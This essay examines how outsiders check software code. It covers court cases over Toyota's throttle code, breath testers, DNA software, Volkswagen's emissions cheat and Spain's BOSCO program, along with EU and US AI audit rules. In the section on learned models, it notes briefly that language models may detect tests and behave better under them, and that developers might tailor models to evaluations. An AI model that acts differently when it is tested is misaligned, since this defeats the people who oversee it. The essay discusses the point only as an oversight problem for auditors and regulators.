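NASA's engineers worked for ten months and analysed more than 280,000 lines of code. At 125 to 400 lines an hour, one person would need 700 to 2,240 hours to read that much code once. The engineers also ran several static analysis tools, built mathematical models of parts of the software and tested cars. In February 2011 they reported that they had found no electronic fault likely to cause the large throttle openings that drivers described. They added that their failure to find proof did not mean such a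 fault could not occur.

A second group of experts read the code for a lawsuit. In September 2007, Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry sped out of control as she left a highway in Oklahoma. The crash seriously injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, an engineer specialising in software for devices, examined Toyota's code in a secure room in Maryland under confidentiality agreements. He and three colleagues from his firm had access for about 18 months, alongside other experts. If all four had worked full-time, they would have spent about 10,800 hours, but the true figure is probably lower.

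Barr told the jury that a single flipped bit in the engine computer's memory could stop one of its programs without warning. The computer ran many small programs, called tasks, and used single bits to record which ones were active. One task calculated the throttle angle and also ran several of the safety checks, so losing it could leave the throttle stuck open and disable some of the protection against that. A device called a watchdog should have restarted the computer when a task stopped, but Toyota had designed it in a way that could leave this failure undetected.

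The experts also found a way that software could corrupt those bits. Toyota had calculated that the program would use at most 41% of the memory reserved for its temporary data. Barr calculated 94%, without counting some functions that call themselves and can use more. Data that overflowed this memory could overwrite the record of active tasks. The experts knew from reading the code which bit to change to stop the task, and they did this in real Camrys and confirmed that the driver could lose control of the throttle. Ordinary road tests would have been very unlikely to produce this failure by chance.

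The two groups disagreed partly because NASA believed the computer's memory could detect and correct a flipped bit, while Barr testified that the main chip in the 2005 Camry had no such protection. NASA was also looking for a likely explanation of complaints across the country, whereas the jury had to decide what had most likely happened to one car. Data recorders from many crashed Toyotas suggested that the drivers had not braked, but the skid marks from Bookout's car suggested that Bookout had.

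In October 2013 the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. The parties settled before the jury decided on punitive damages. Barr had shown that the software could fail dangerously, which NASA had not done. But nobody could show that a bit had flipped in Bookout's car, because restarting the engine would have removed the evidence. The verdict is therefore stronger evidence about the quality of the code than about the cause of the crash.

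### A breath tester and DNA software

In *State v. Chun*, New Jersey drivers accused of drunk driving challenged the Alcotest 7110, a breath tester made by Draeger. The state's Supreme Court sent the case back for an examination of the source code before making its final decision. Draeger chose SysTest Labs to read the code, and the defendants chose Base One Technologies.

Base One's automatic analysis produced thousands of warnings, many of them about programming style. The important finding was a single error in how the program handled a third breath sample. Normally a driver gives two samples, and the machine measures each one in two ways. If the results are too far apart, the driver gives a third. The program had not set aside enough memory for the extra readings, so it could overwrite some of the data and report a wrong alcohol level. Testing the machine with two consistent samples would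 not have revealed this error.

In March 2008 the court ruled that the machine was reliable enough to use, subject to several conditions, despite its untidy code. It ordered the state to have the error corrected, even though the error was rare, and gave a formula for recalculating affected results from the readings on the printout. This was a sensible way to treat a long list of findings.

Ten years later the same court had to throw out more than 20,000 results from these machines because of a problem that reading the code could not have revealed. Prosecutors had accused a police sergeant of calibrating the machines without checking the temperature with a thermometer, a step the code did not control.

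*State v. Pickett* concerned the terms on which a defendant's experts can see code. Prosecutors accused Corey Pickett of a fatal 2017 shooting in Jersey City, and the evidence included mixtures of several people's DNA. A program called TrueAllele had calculated how much more probable each mixture would be if Pickett had contributed to it than if he had not. Its maker, Cybergenetics, offered to let the defence inspect the code, but only under close supervision and with a $1 million penalty if the expert leaked anything.

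TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code. Its founder argued that a reviewer covering ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read it. At the rates that studies of code review support, one reading would take between 425 and 1,360 hours, so his estimate is at least 12 times too high. Even 425 hours is a lot of work for a defence team, and complex statistical code may need the slowest of these rates or an even slower one. A team could start with the functions that affect the disputed calculation.

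In February 2021 an appeals court ordered that the defence's experts be given access to the code, under a protective order to keep the company's secrets confidential. The court noted that people with ties to the company had taken part in many of the studies supporting the software. Its ruling was about access, so it contains no findings from the code itself.

In 2016 a federal judge let a defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, examine the source code of the DNA program that New York City's medical examiner had developed. Adams found a function that dropped some of the data from the calculation without notifying the user. The laboratory defended its results, but analysts had been presenting the program's numbers in court, and defendants could not challenge a step they didn't know existed.

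### Volkswagen's test detector

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software detected when they were being tested. In 2013 and 2014, engineers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of several diesel cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

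Researchers from Ruhr University Bochum and the University of California San Diego later worked out how it operated. They did not have the source code, so they analysed the machine instructions in the firmware, the finished program inside the engine computer, with help from leaked technical documents. They obtained the firmware from sources that included Volkswagen's repair website.

Official tests follow a fixed schedule of speeds, so the distance a car has travelled at each moment is predictable. The software compared the car's distance with stored curves. It kept the emissions controls working fully as long as the car stayed close to one of the curves, and could reduce the controls once the car departed from all of the curves. The researchers then wrote a program that searched for this kind of comparison in about 900 firmware versions spanning eight years, and found it in about 400.

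Each group needed the other's evidence. Before the road tests, anyone reading the code would have had to find a few suspicious comparisons among a very large number of harmless ones, with only vague names and no explanation to guide them. The road tests showed that something was wrong, but not whether the cause was a deliberate trick or a badly designed engine. The researchers could show from the firmware that the computer was checking whether the car was being tested.

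### Seven years to obtain BOSCO

Spain gives poorer households a discount on their electricity, and a program named BOSCO checks who qualifies. Existing recipients had to reapply by the end of 2018. FSFE, a group that campaigns for free software and supports publishing government code, reports in *The social value of the freedom to study source code* that about 1.5 million were approved, compared with 2.4 million under the old rules and an estimated 4.5 million who met the new criteria. The gap doesn't prove that the program was wrong, since many eligible people may never have applied.

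Civio, a Spanish non-profit that investigates public bodies, had built an online tool to help people work out whether they qualified. Some of the people it had told to apply then told Civio that they had been refused. In 2018 Civio asked the ministry for the technical specification, the test results, the source code and any other documents that would explain how the program worked, according to El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo*.

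In February 2019, Spain's transparency council granted access to everything except the code. The documents were enough to expose a fault in the program. According to Canòdrom's *When the Supreme Court wakes you up from your nap*, it automatically refused the discount to widows who had marked themselves as pensioners, even if their incomes were low enough to qualify, and did not tell them they had ticked the wrong box. FSFE describes the fault slightly differently, saying that the widow in one complaint was entitled to the discount whatever her income.

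Civio therefore found BOSCO's best-known error without reading its code. This supports Kroll and colleagues' view that disclosing code is not always necessary. But programmers can make mistakes when they implement a specification, and Civio still wanted to read the code to look for them.

Two lower courts refused to order the release of the code. Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the judgment that settled the case, reports that they held that the government owned the copyright in the program and that releasing the code would make the program easier to attack. A technology official at the ministry that ran the system warned that an attacker could study the code, find an unknown flaw and reach sensitive records, such as whether an applicant had a disability or had suffered domestic violence. He also thought attackers might use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

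The government's lawyer also argued that BOSCO was only a tool and that people could still challenge the decision it led to. But a person who gets an unexplained refusal may not know what to challenge. Another obstacle, El Derecho points out, is that the electricity company makes the final decision to leave the discount off a bill. An applicant would therefore have to use consumer law against the company, although the error was in the government's program.

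At the hearing in July 2025, Civio asked the judges, if they would not release all the code, to release the part that made the decision, so that it could compare the conditions there with those in the law. This kind of comparison resembles requirements tracing in aviation, and it would suit many disputes in which most of the program is irrelevant.

The Supreme Court ruled for Civio in September 2025 and ordered the government to provide the source code. In Civio's account, the judges gave weight to the fact that BOSCO made decisions automatically and gave no reasons. They also noted that an error in a program has a "multiplier effect", because it can deny the same right to thousands of people. No independent authority was checking such programs. The code contained none of the applicants' personal data. The judges accepted that disclosure can create security risks but said that courts must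 weigh the actual risks in each case, because the government could otherwise use the same general warning to keep every program secret.

Despite the order, the government had still not handed over the code by the end of 2025, and Civio made enforcing the judgment one of its goals for 2026. In August 2026 the Digital Freedom Fund described a €25,000 grant to help Civio use the ruling against other public bodies. The money will pay for a survey of which bodies are failing to comply and for preparing two or three new cases, according to Vink (2026), in *Hidden automated decisions for social services*. At the end of that month, the English version of Civio's *News* page had no announcement that the code had arrived. This is only weak evidence that it hadn't, since Civio works mainly in Spanish, but the errors Civio has described publicly still come from the documents it obtained in 2019.

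The ruling applies only in Spain. FSFE notes that a 2016 French law counts source code among the government documents people can request, though French courts have sometimes blocked access. Dutch courts refused to release the code of an app for watching parliamentary debates.

### What a record of checking is worth after harm

In most negligence cases, the injured person has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A record of who checked the code, what they found and how the developer responded can help show that the developer was careful. Without one, the developer has to rely on employees' memories, perhaps years later. Barr criticised Toyota for reviewing code inadequately, not keeping track of those reviews and having no system to track bugs. The jury could treat these failings as evidence of carelessness even though none was itself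 the fault in the throttle.

A developer can't defend itself simply by showing that it checked as much as its competitors. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for losses in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugboat companies supplied radios at the time, but the court said a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a reasonable precaution. An AI company that checks its graders no more carefully than other AI companies could lose for the same reason.

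A record can also hurt the company that made it. Suppose a reviewer reports that an AI agent can send payments without confirmation, and a manager approves the release anyway. If customers lose money, their lawyers will use the report to show that the company knew of the danger. Writing less down about critical code would still be a mistake, even if some companies conclude that it is safer, because they would lose their best evidence of care and find the fault harder to fix.

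The British Post Office scandal shows the value of a list of known faults. British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many on evidence from an accounting system named Horizon that showed money missing. Fujitsu, which supplied the system, kept a log of known errors, which the Post Office at first resisted disclosing when former postmasters sued. The log became important evidence in the 2019 High Court judgment that found Horizon had contained bugs capable of causing such shortfalls. Reading such a log takes far less time than finding the same bugs in the code.

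### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They do not have to prove that the developer was careless. The rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and each member state has to write them into its own law.

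The new directive explicitly defines software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet, and treats the developer as a manufacturer. Source code on its own is not a product, because the directive classes it as information. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business. But a company that puts a free library into its own commercial product can be liable for a defect in that library.

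A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A developer also remains responsible for defects it introduces in later updates or leaves in place by failing to supply a necessary security update. Careful approval of version 1 would therefore give a company little protection if version 2 injured someone.

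The directive's rules on evidence are its most important part for code checks. Suppose a program uses a learned model to set the dose for an insulin pump, and a patient is hospitalized after an overdose. If the patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which might include test results, the list of known bugs, and the code that limits the dose. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it must protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that people can understand, so handing over a million lines of code without explanation may not satisfy the order.

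If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the pump was defective. It must also presume this if the pump did not comply with a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the patient has the evidence but finds the system too complex to explain, the patient can show that a defect was likely, and the court can presume the rest. The manufacturer may then try to prove otherwise, and a good record of checking would help.

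The record would not be a complete defence. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may limit this defence. The defence does not cover a fault that the manufacturer's own reviewers worked hard to find but missed, if someone else could have found it. For example, a reversed sign in a dose calculation would be discoverable even if four people had approved it.

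The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so a family that BOSCO wrongly refused could not use it to recover the discount. Someone whom a hiring program rejected because of their sex could not use the directive either. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI, which would have made some negligence claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

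### Lawsuits over AI systems

It is hard to find a case in which a court required that outsiders be allowed to inspect a chatbot's source code and made the results public. The federal court for northern California, where many people have sued AI companies, has a model order for inspecting code in commercial disputes. Under this order, experts read the code on a computer without internet access and can print only limited portions. This arrangement resembles the one for Toyota and could work for training code and harnesses.

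The better-known disputes so far have been about data. After the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI let the newspaper's lawyers and experts search its training data on computers OpenAI controlled. They had spent more than 150 hours searching by November 2024, when OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased some of their work. OpenAI recovered much of it, but not the original folders and file names, and blamed a change the newspaper's side had requested. A court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. The newspaper wanted to know what the model was trained on and what output it gave users, and the source code alone would not have shown either.

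Records of what a system did also mattered in a case against Tesla. In August 2025 a Florida jury found the company partly responsible for a 2019 death involving its Autopilot driving system and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Before the trial, an expert for the victims had recovered crash data from the car's computer after Tesla said it could not find the data.

### Which lessons apply to learned models

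A fatal crash in 2018 shows which parts of a learned system an investigator can explain. An Uber test car in Arizona struck Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. When the software finally identified the danger, its programming delayed hard braking by one second to avoid reacting to false alarms.

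The changing classifications came from a trained model, but people had written the rule that discarded her earlier positions and the rule that delayed braking. A reviewer who asked what would happen if the model kept changing its classification could have questioned both rules before the car went on the road. Reviewers could examine a chatbot's harness in the same way, because it should remain safe when the model makes a mistake.

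The Toyota method of finding a weakness in the code and then triggering it on purpose also works for graders, filters and permission checks. It works less well inside a model. Barr could identify the bit that stopped the throttle task and explain why it did, but an expert who changes one of a model's billions of weights will usually see no effect. Researchers can change a model's answers by changing larger patterns inside it, but they cannot yet trace most answers to a cause as precisely as Barr did.

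A deception like Volkswagen's would be harder to prove in a language model. Language models can sometimes distinguish tests from ordinary use, and they may behave better in tests as a result. If a programmer had written this behaviour into the harness, a reader could find it there, as the researchers did in the firmware. But if the model learned it in training, there may be no line of code that produces it and no person who intended it. Investigators would then have to compare the system's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, as the West Virginia engineers did.

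Investigators can try to reproduce a failure after an accident only if the developer has kept the right evidence. For a chatbot, that means the exact weights, the standing instructions, the settings, the conversation, and the versions of the serving code and filters. Even with all of these, some failures may not recur. The compiler bug in Claude's serving code came and went depending on how many requests a chip was handling at once, so an investigator who replayed only a user's question could have received a good answer.

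## What does the law require before deployment, and who does the checking?

The EU's AI Act and the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois mostly require developers to write documents, run tests and publish reports. None of them requires anyone to read an AI system's code before its release, though European authorities can demand the code in some circumstances. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire outside auditors, who may need to read some of the code.

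### What the AI Act asks of developers

The Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or identifying people by their faces, and Annex I lists laws on products that may contain AI, such as medical devices and lifts. The rules were originally due to start on August 2, 2027 for the products in Annex I. For the uses in Annex III, the original date was August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for the products in Annex I. For most systems already on the market by then, the rules will apply only if someone significantly changes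 the design.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. This requirement of the Act is not a duty to check software. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice faults, overrule its output and stop it. They should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

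Article 14 sets its strictest requirements for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. If a stadium camera matches a visitor's face to a photograph of a banned fan, for example, staff may not act on the match until two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The two people compare faces, so if a fault in the program makes it worse at recognising a particular group, they may correct individual mistakes, but they are not responsible for finding the cause.

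Developers also have to write technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists its contents, which include the system's architecture, its general logic, what it is designed to optimise for, the data used in training and the versions of relevant software, but not the source code. The people responsible for the tests must date and sign the test reports. These signatures are the closest thing on the list to a named person's approval, and they cover only the tests.

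A sincere description can still hide a fault. In the earlier example of an arithmetic grader, the developer could write that the program rewards correct answers in any format. This is what the engineer intended, but the description would be the same for the faulty ten lines and the repaired version, so an assessor who had only the document could not tell which one the developer was using.

Before release, the system must undergo a conformity assessment to determine whether it meets the Act's requirements. For most uses in Annex III, including hiring, education and public benefits, the European Commission's *Article 43* leaves this to the developer. Developers of biometric systems can also assess their own systems if they have fully applied the official technical standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved to assess products. If the police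 or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority does the assessment. Products in Annex I follow the procedures in their own laws, and the Omnibus makes clear that adding AI to a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use an outside assessor.

Notified bodies work mainly from documents, data and tests. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, they can see all the training and test data they need, demand further tests, and run their own if the developer's are unsatisfactory. They can ask for the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable methods have failed. The annex doesn't mention source code, but the developer must let the notified body enter the premises where it builds and tests the system, and must share "all necessary information". An assessor could reasonably argue that such information includes the code of a safety filter.

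The developer must also report planned changes that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether they require a new assessment. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning after release do not require a new assessment if the developer specified them in advance. This rule resembles the FDA's change control plans for medical devices.

### When European authorities can ask for the code

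The European Commission's *Article 74* gives the authorities that supervise products on the market full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training and testing data, where they need it for their work. They can obtain the source code only if they give reasons and need the code to judge whether the system complies. They must also have exhausted the tests and checks based on the developer's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

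Suppose an authority suspects that a program for ranking job applicants marks women down. It would first study the documentation and the training data. It could then submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. If the scores differ consistently, the authority has its evidence without needing the code. If they differ only on some days, and the authority can't find the reason in the documentation, it could ask for the code that prepares applications for the model.

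This order suits behaviour that a model learned, which the code would not show anyway, but it suits hidden software faults much less well. The authority has to explain why the documents are insufficient, and documents that omit an unknown fault will usually look complete. In July 2025, for example, nobody who read xAI's published instructions for Grok would have had grounds to ask for the outdated code that was adding other lines to them.

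The Omnibus gives these powers to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, for most systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office can make a simple request, which the company may refuse, or issue a binding decision. If the company ignores the decision, the AI Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. Its officials can also enter business premises, copy records and question staff, but only at premises in the EU, so a developer that keeps its code and engineers in California would be harder to inspect.

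A chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, so Article 74 will often not cover its code. The European Commission's *Article 92* is more relevant because it lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission can request access to the model through "appropriate technical means and tools, including source code" and appoint independent experts. This power has applied since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

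Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted that July, the Commission can ask for the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for permission to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It can request all the access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the developer turn off logs that would record what the evaluators do. Turning off the logs would make it harder for a developer to tailor the model to the tests, a risk that Casper and colleagues raised.

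It is less clear whether the Commission could see the code that trained a model. The regulation gives it access to the elements of the model that an evaluation needs, but doesn't mention training code, graders or training environments. A developer might argue that a grader is not part of the finished model. The Commission could reply that it may ask for the same access as the company's employees, who can read the grader.

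The AI Office doesn't have to evaluate a model before its release, and developers don't have to wait for approval. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage. But the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before release, apart from testing in real-world conditions, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. So it probably wouldn't have applied to OpenAI's 2019 experiment with the reversed sign.

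### State laws and the White House accord

In the United States, the states have passed most of the legislation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Neither law requires an independent audit. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

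The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. The act requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with it (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement covers companies that earned more than $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits don't start until a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

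The audits depend heavily on what a company has promised. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* requires each large developer to write a safety framework and review it at least once a year. The framework covers catastrophic risk, which the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* defines as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The bugs that made Claude's answers worse in 2025 would have fallen far below this threshold.

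McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) reports that auditors can see the unredacted materials they reasonably need. These could include code. Suppose a company promises in its framework that a filter screens every question about biological weapons. To check this, an auditor would have to test the filter and read the serving code for any route that bypasses it. An auditor who asked only whether the company had followed its written procedures might do neither.

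Because the audit is annual, a developer could release a new model soon after one audit and well before the next. The only duty the act ties to a release is publishing a transparency report before or at deployment. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of that. Lawmakers also made clear that the act doesn't let private citizens sue, according to Capitol News Illinois.

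California added two laws about auditors on September 9, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives that date for the governor's approval of SB 813, which creates a voluntary system in which a state agency oversees "independent verification organizations" that assess AI models. The law takes effect on January 1, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. The other law, AB 1405, sets up a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

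An earlier version of SB 813 defined an audit as a check of an AI system against state law or an advanced safety standard, according to the California Assembly's *SB 813* analysis. The audit could include reading code if the standard required it. The two laws are more likely to improve the supply of auditors than to make a reluctant company hire one.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Its commitments concern how a company governs itself, and an external auditor could probably do its part without reading any source code.

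| Rule | Who checks | When | Does the check reach code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most uses in Annex III | The developer | Before release, from December 2027 | Not necessarily |
| AI Act, Article 74 | A national authority or the AI Office | Usually after release | Yes, as a last resort |
| AI Act, Article 92 | The AI Office or its experts | When the AI Office decides, since August 2026 | Yes, if the Commission asks |
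| California and New York transparency laws | The developer | On the developer's own schedule and at release | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor | Every year from 2028 | Only if the auditor reasonably needs it |
| California SB 813 | A verification organisation | If the developer chooses, from 2027 | Depends on the standard |
| White House accord | An external auditor | Voluntary | Probably not |

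### Trade agreements that protect source code

A government that insisted on reading the code of every imported AI system might breach a trade agreement. Several recent agreements bar governments from demanding source code as a condition of letting foreign software into the country. Companies wanted these clauses because they feared officials would pass their code to local competitors.

The USMCA, the 2020 trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, bars each country from requiring access to source code owned by someone from another member country, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. But a regulator or court can demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, if it protects the code from unauthorised disclosure.

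If Canada suspected that an American company's chatbot had broken Canadian law, a Canadian regulator could therefore ask for the code. If Canada made every American developer submit its code before selling a chatbot there, the developers could object that this was a condition for sale. Canada might reply that each check was a specific inspection, but whether that argument would succeed is uncertain. A law that gave private auditors access would have a further problem, because the exception names only regulators and courts. The clause doesn't cover how a government treats its own companies, so it wouldn't stop Illinois from giving auditors access to an American developer's code.

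Other agreements set different limits. The CPTPP, a trade agreement among countries around the Pacific, protects only mass-market software and leaves out software for critical infrastructure. The EU's agreement with Britain has exceptions for courts, competition authorities and regulators who protect people's safety online. The EU's later agreement with New Zealand lets regulators and conformity assessment bodies see code before or after a sale to check that it complies with the law, including discrimination law. The New Zealand agreement is the best model for a country that wants to keep the option of checking AI systems before release.

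The American government has also become less sure about these clauses. In October 2023 it stopped supporting one in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying that countries needed room to decide their own policies on source code. The text negotiators published in 2024 did not include one.

### Employees, auditors and officials

The law leaves most of the checking to developers, so the quality of the checking depends on whom they choose to do it. Employees know the code best, and an outsider would have to learn it from scratch. Employees are also the only people who can realistically read every change before it goes into the codebase, and using them keeps the company's secrets in-house. But their employer decides their pay and the release date, and a reviewer who finds a serious fault the night before a launch may be pressured to call it minor.

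Outside auditors are less likely to share the assumptions of the people who wrote the code, and they may have seen the same mistake at another company. However, they need time to learn the system, and their independence depends on their contract. Letting each side choose its own firm, as in the New Jersey breath-tester case, is a simple way to keep either side from controlling the result, but it means paying for two firms.

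Officials can compel a company to cooperate and don't depend on its fees. Their main difficulty is finding people who understand the systems. When the European Commission appoints an expert under Article 92, it must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contract with an AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can submit reasoned objections to the choice. The requirement to consider these ties is sensible, but it could discourage the Commission from choosing people with the most recent experience of training large models, even though it could still appoint someone with a recent contract.

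Governments also have interests of their own. They buy AI systems, want their countries' companies to succeed, and sometimes run faulty programs themselves, as Spain's government did with BOSCO.

A good arrangement would give each group the work it does best. Employees would review every change. Outside auditors would confirm that those reviews took place and review the critical code themselves. Officials would set the rules, approve the auditors and demand access when a company refused it. Current laws contain parts of this arrangement, but none contains all of it.

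### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for outside checks. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than about a year behind the best. In what it calls a frontier AI audit, an outside party uses non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. Some of the paper's more than 40 authors work for organisations whose business is testing AI systems and which would probably gain work from mandatory audits. Most of the authors have not endorsed every claim in the paper.

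Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company. An auditor who examines only the model could miss risks from how it works with other software, who can access it, or how managers make decisions. Published faults at AI companies support this. Some arose between components, and a reviewer who checked one component at a time could have missed most of those.

Audits differ in how much they can establish, so the plan has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They range from audits of particular systems over a limited time to continuous verification that would be reliable even if the developer were dishonest.

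| Level | What auditors do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine particular systems for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
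| AAL-3 | Take less for granted and cover the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verify continuously and rule out any significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors get more access as the level and scope of the audit increase. This can include access to the inside of the model, the training process, records of the company's computer use and decisions, and interviews with staff. An auditor would find the training code and the graders by examining the training process.

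Brundage and colleagues judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons, and research on verified training supports that judgement. Researchers cannot yet verify which code and data produced a leading model's weights, so an auditor who reads the training code has to trust the developer that this code was the code used.

An audit can also go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors list the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding expire automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would study slow-changing matters, such as management, at regular intervals, return after a major release or a serious incident, and use automatic monitoring for settings that change often. This approach suits software much better than Illinois's annual audit. If an auditor had approved Claude's serving code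 in early August 2025, the approval should have lapsed later that month, when engineers rewrote the step that chooses each token.

### Cost, leaks and who pays

Audits take money and time that a small company may not have. Brundage and colleagues propose to start with the lower levels, ask more only of the most advanced developers, and automate whatever they can. Illinois exempts smaller companies from its audits. The fee is a weak objection for a company with billions in revenue, but a shortage of competent auditors is a more serious problem, because expanding the supply too quickly could produce auditors who just tick boxes. The AI Act already requires the Commission to consider whether the notified bodies have the capacity before it extends outside assessment to more high-risk uses.

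Developers also worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire to break into their systems. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the developer's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. If some material is too sensitive even for that, an AI system could analyse it and give the auditors a summary.

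The first suggestion has worked elsewhere. Toyota's code stayed in a secure room while experts studied it for the Bookout case. The second has a serious weakness when applied to code, because a fault may be a single character that a summary leaves out. The auditors would also have to trust whoever chose and instructed the AI system. Summaries might be good enough for a long record of management meetings, but people should read a grader's code themselves.

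Confidentiality agreements also have limits. An auditor who no longer has the code will still remember a clever training method, and might later work for a competitor. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction.

The objection with the most history is that auditors may go easy on the companies that pay them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and Congress later created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise the auditors of publicly traded companies.

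Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation. They would also make auditors disclose their financial ties and would standardise their contracts, so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient firm. McDermott reports that the Illinois law doesn't let a developer tie the auditor's pay to the result. This removes the most direct incentive to favour the developer, but an auditor who wants the same contract next year still has a reason to be lenient.

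Changing who chooses the auditor would help more than regulating the fee. Annex VII of the AI Act lets developers choose their notified body, though they must declare that they haven't made the same application to another one. The Omnibus removes that choice for a small group of systems, mainly biometric ones whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. The developer still pays, but applies to the Commission, which assigns the assessment to a notified body and can withdraw it if the work is poor. Illinois requires each developer to hire its own auditor.

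## Can people still check the code when AI writes most of it?

People can still check the most dangerous code closely, but where AI writes most of the code, they no longer check all of it. At the company with the best records, nearly a third of changes got no human review, and most of the others were approved without comment. AI reviewers now look at most changes there. In tests, these reviewers find many bugs, including some that people miss, but they are much weaker at judging whether a change is what the project needs.

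### A company that doubled its output

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He, Agarwal and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at an unnamed company that sells a customer-support platform. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each merged per month, and gave them a year to do it. The company set no limit on their use of AI tools.

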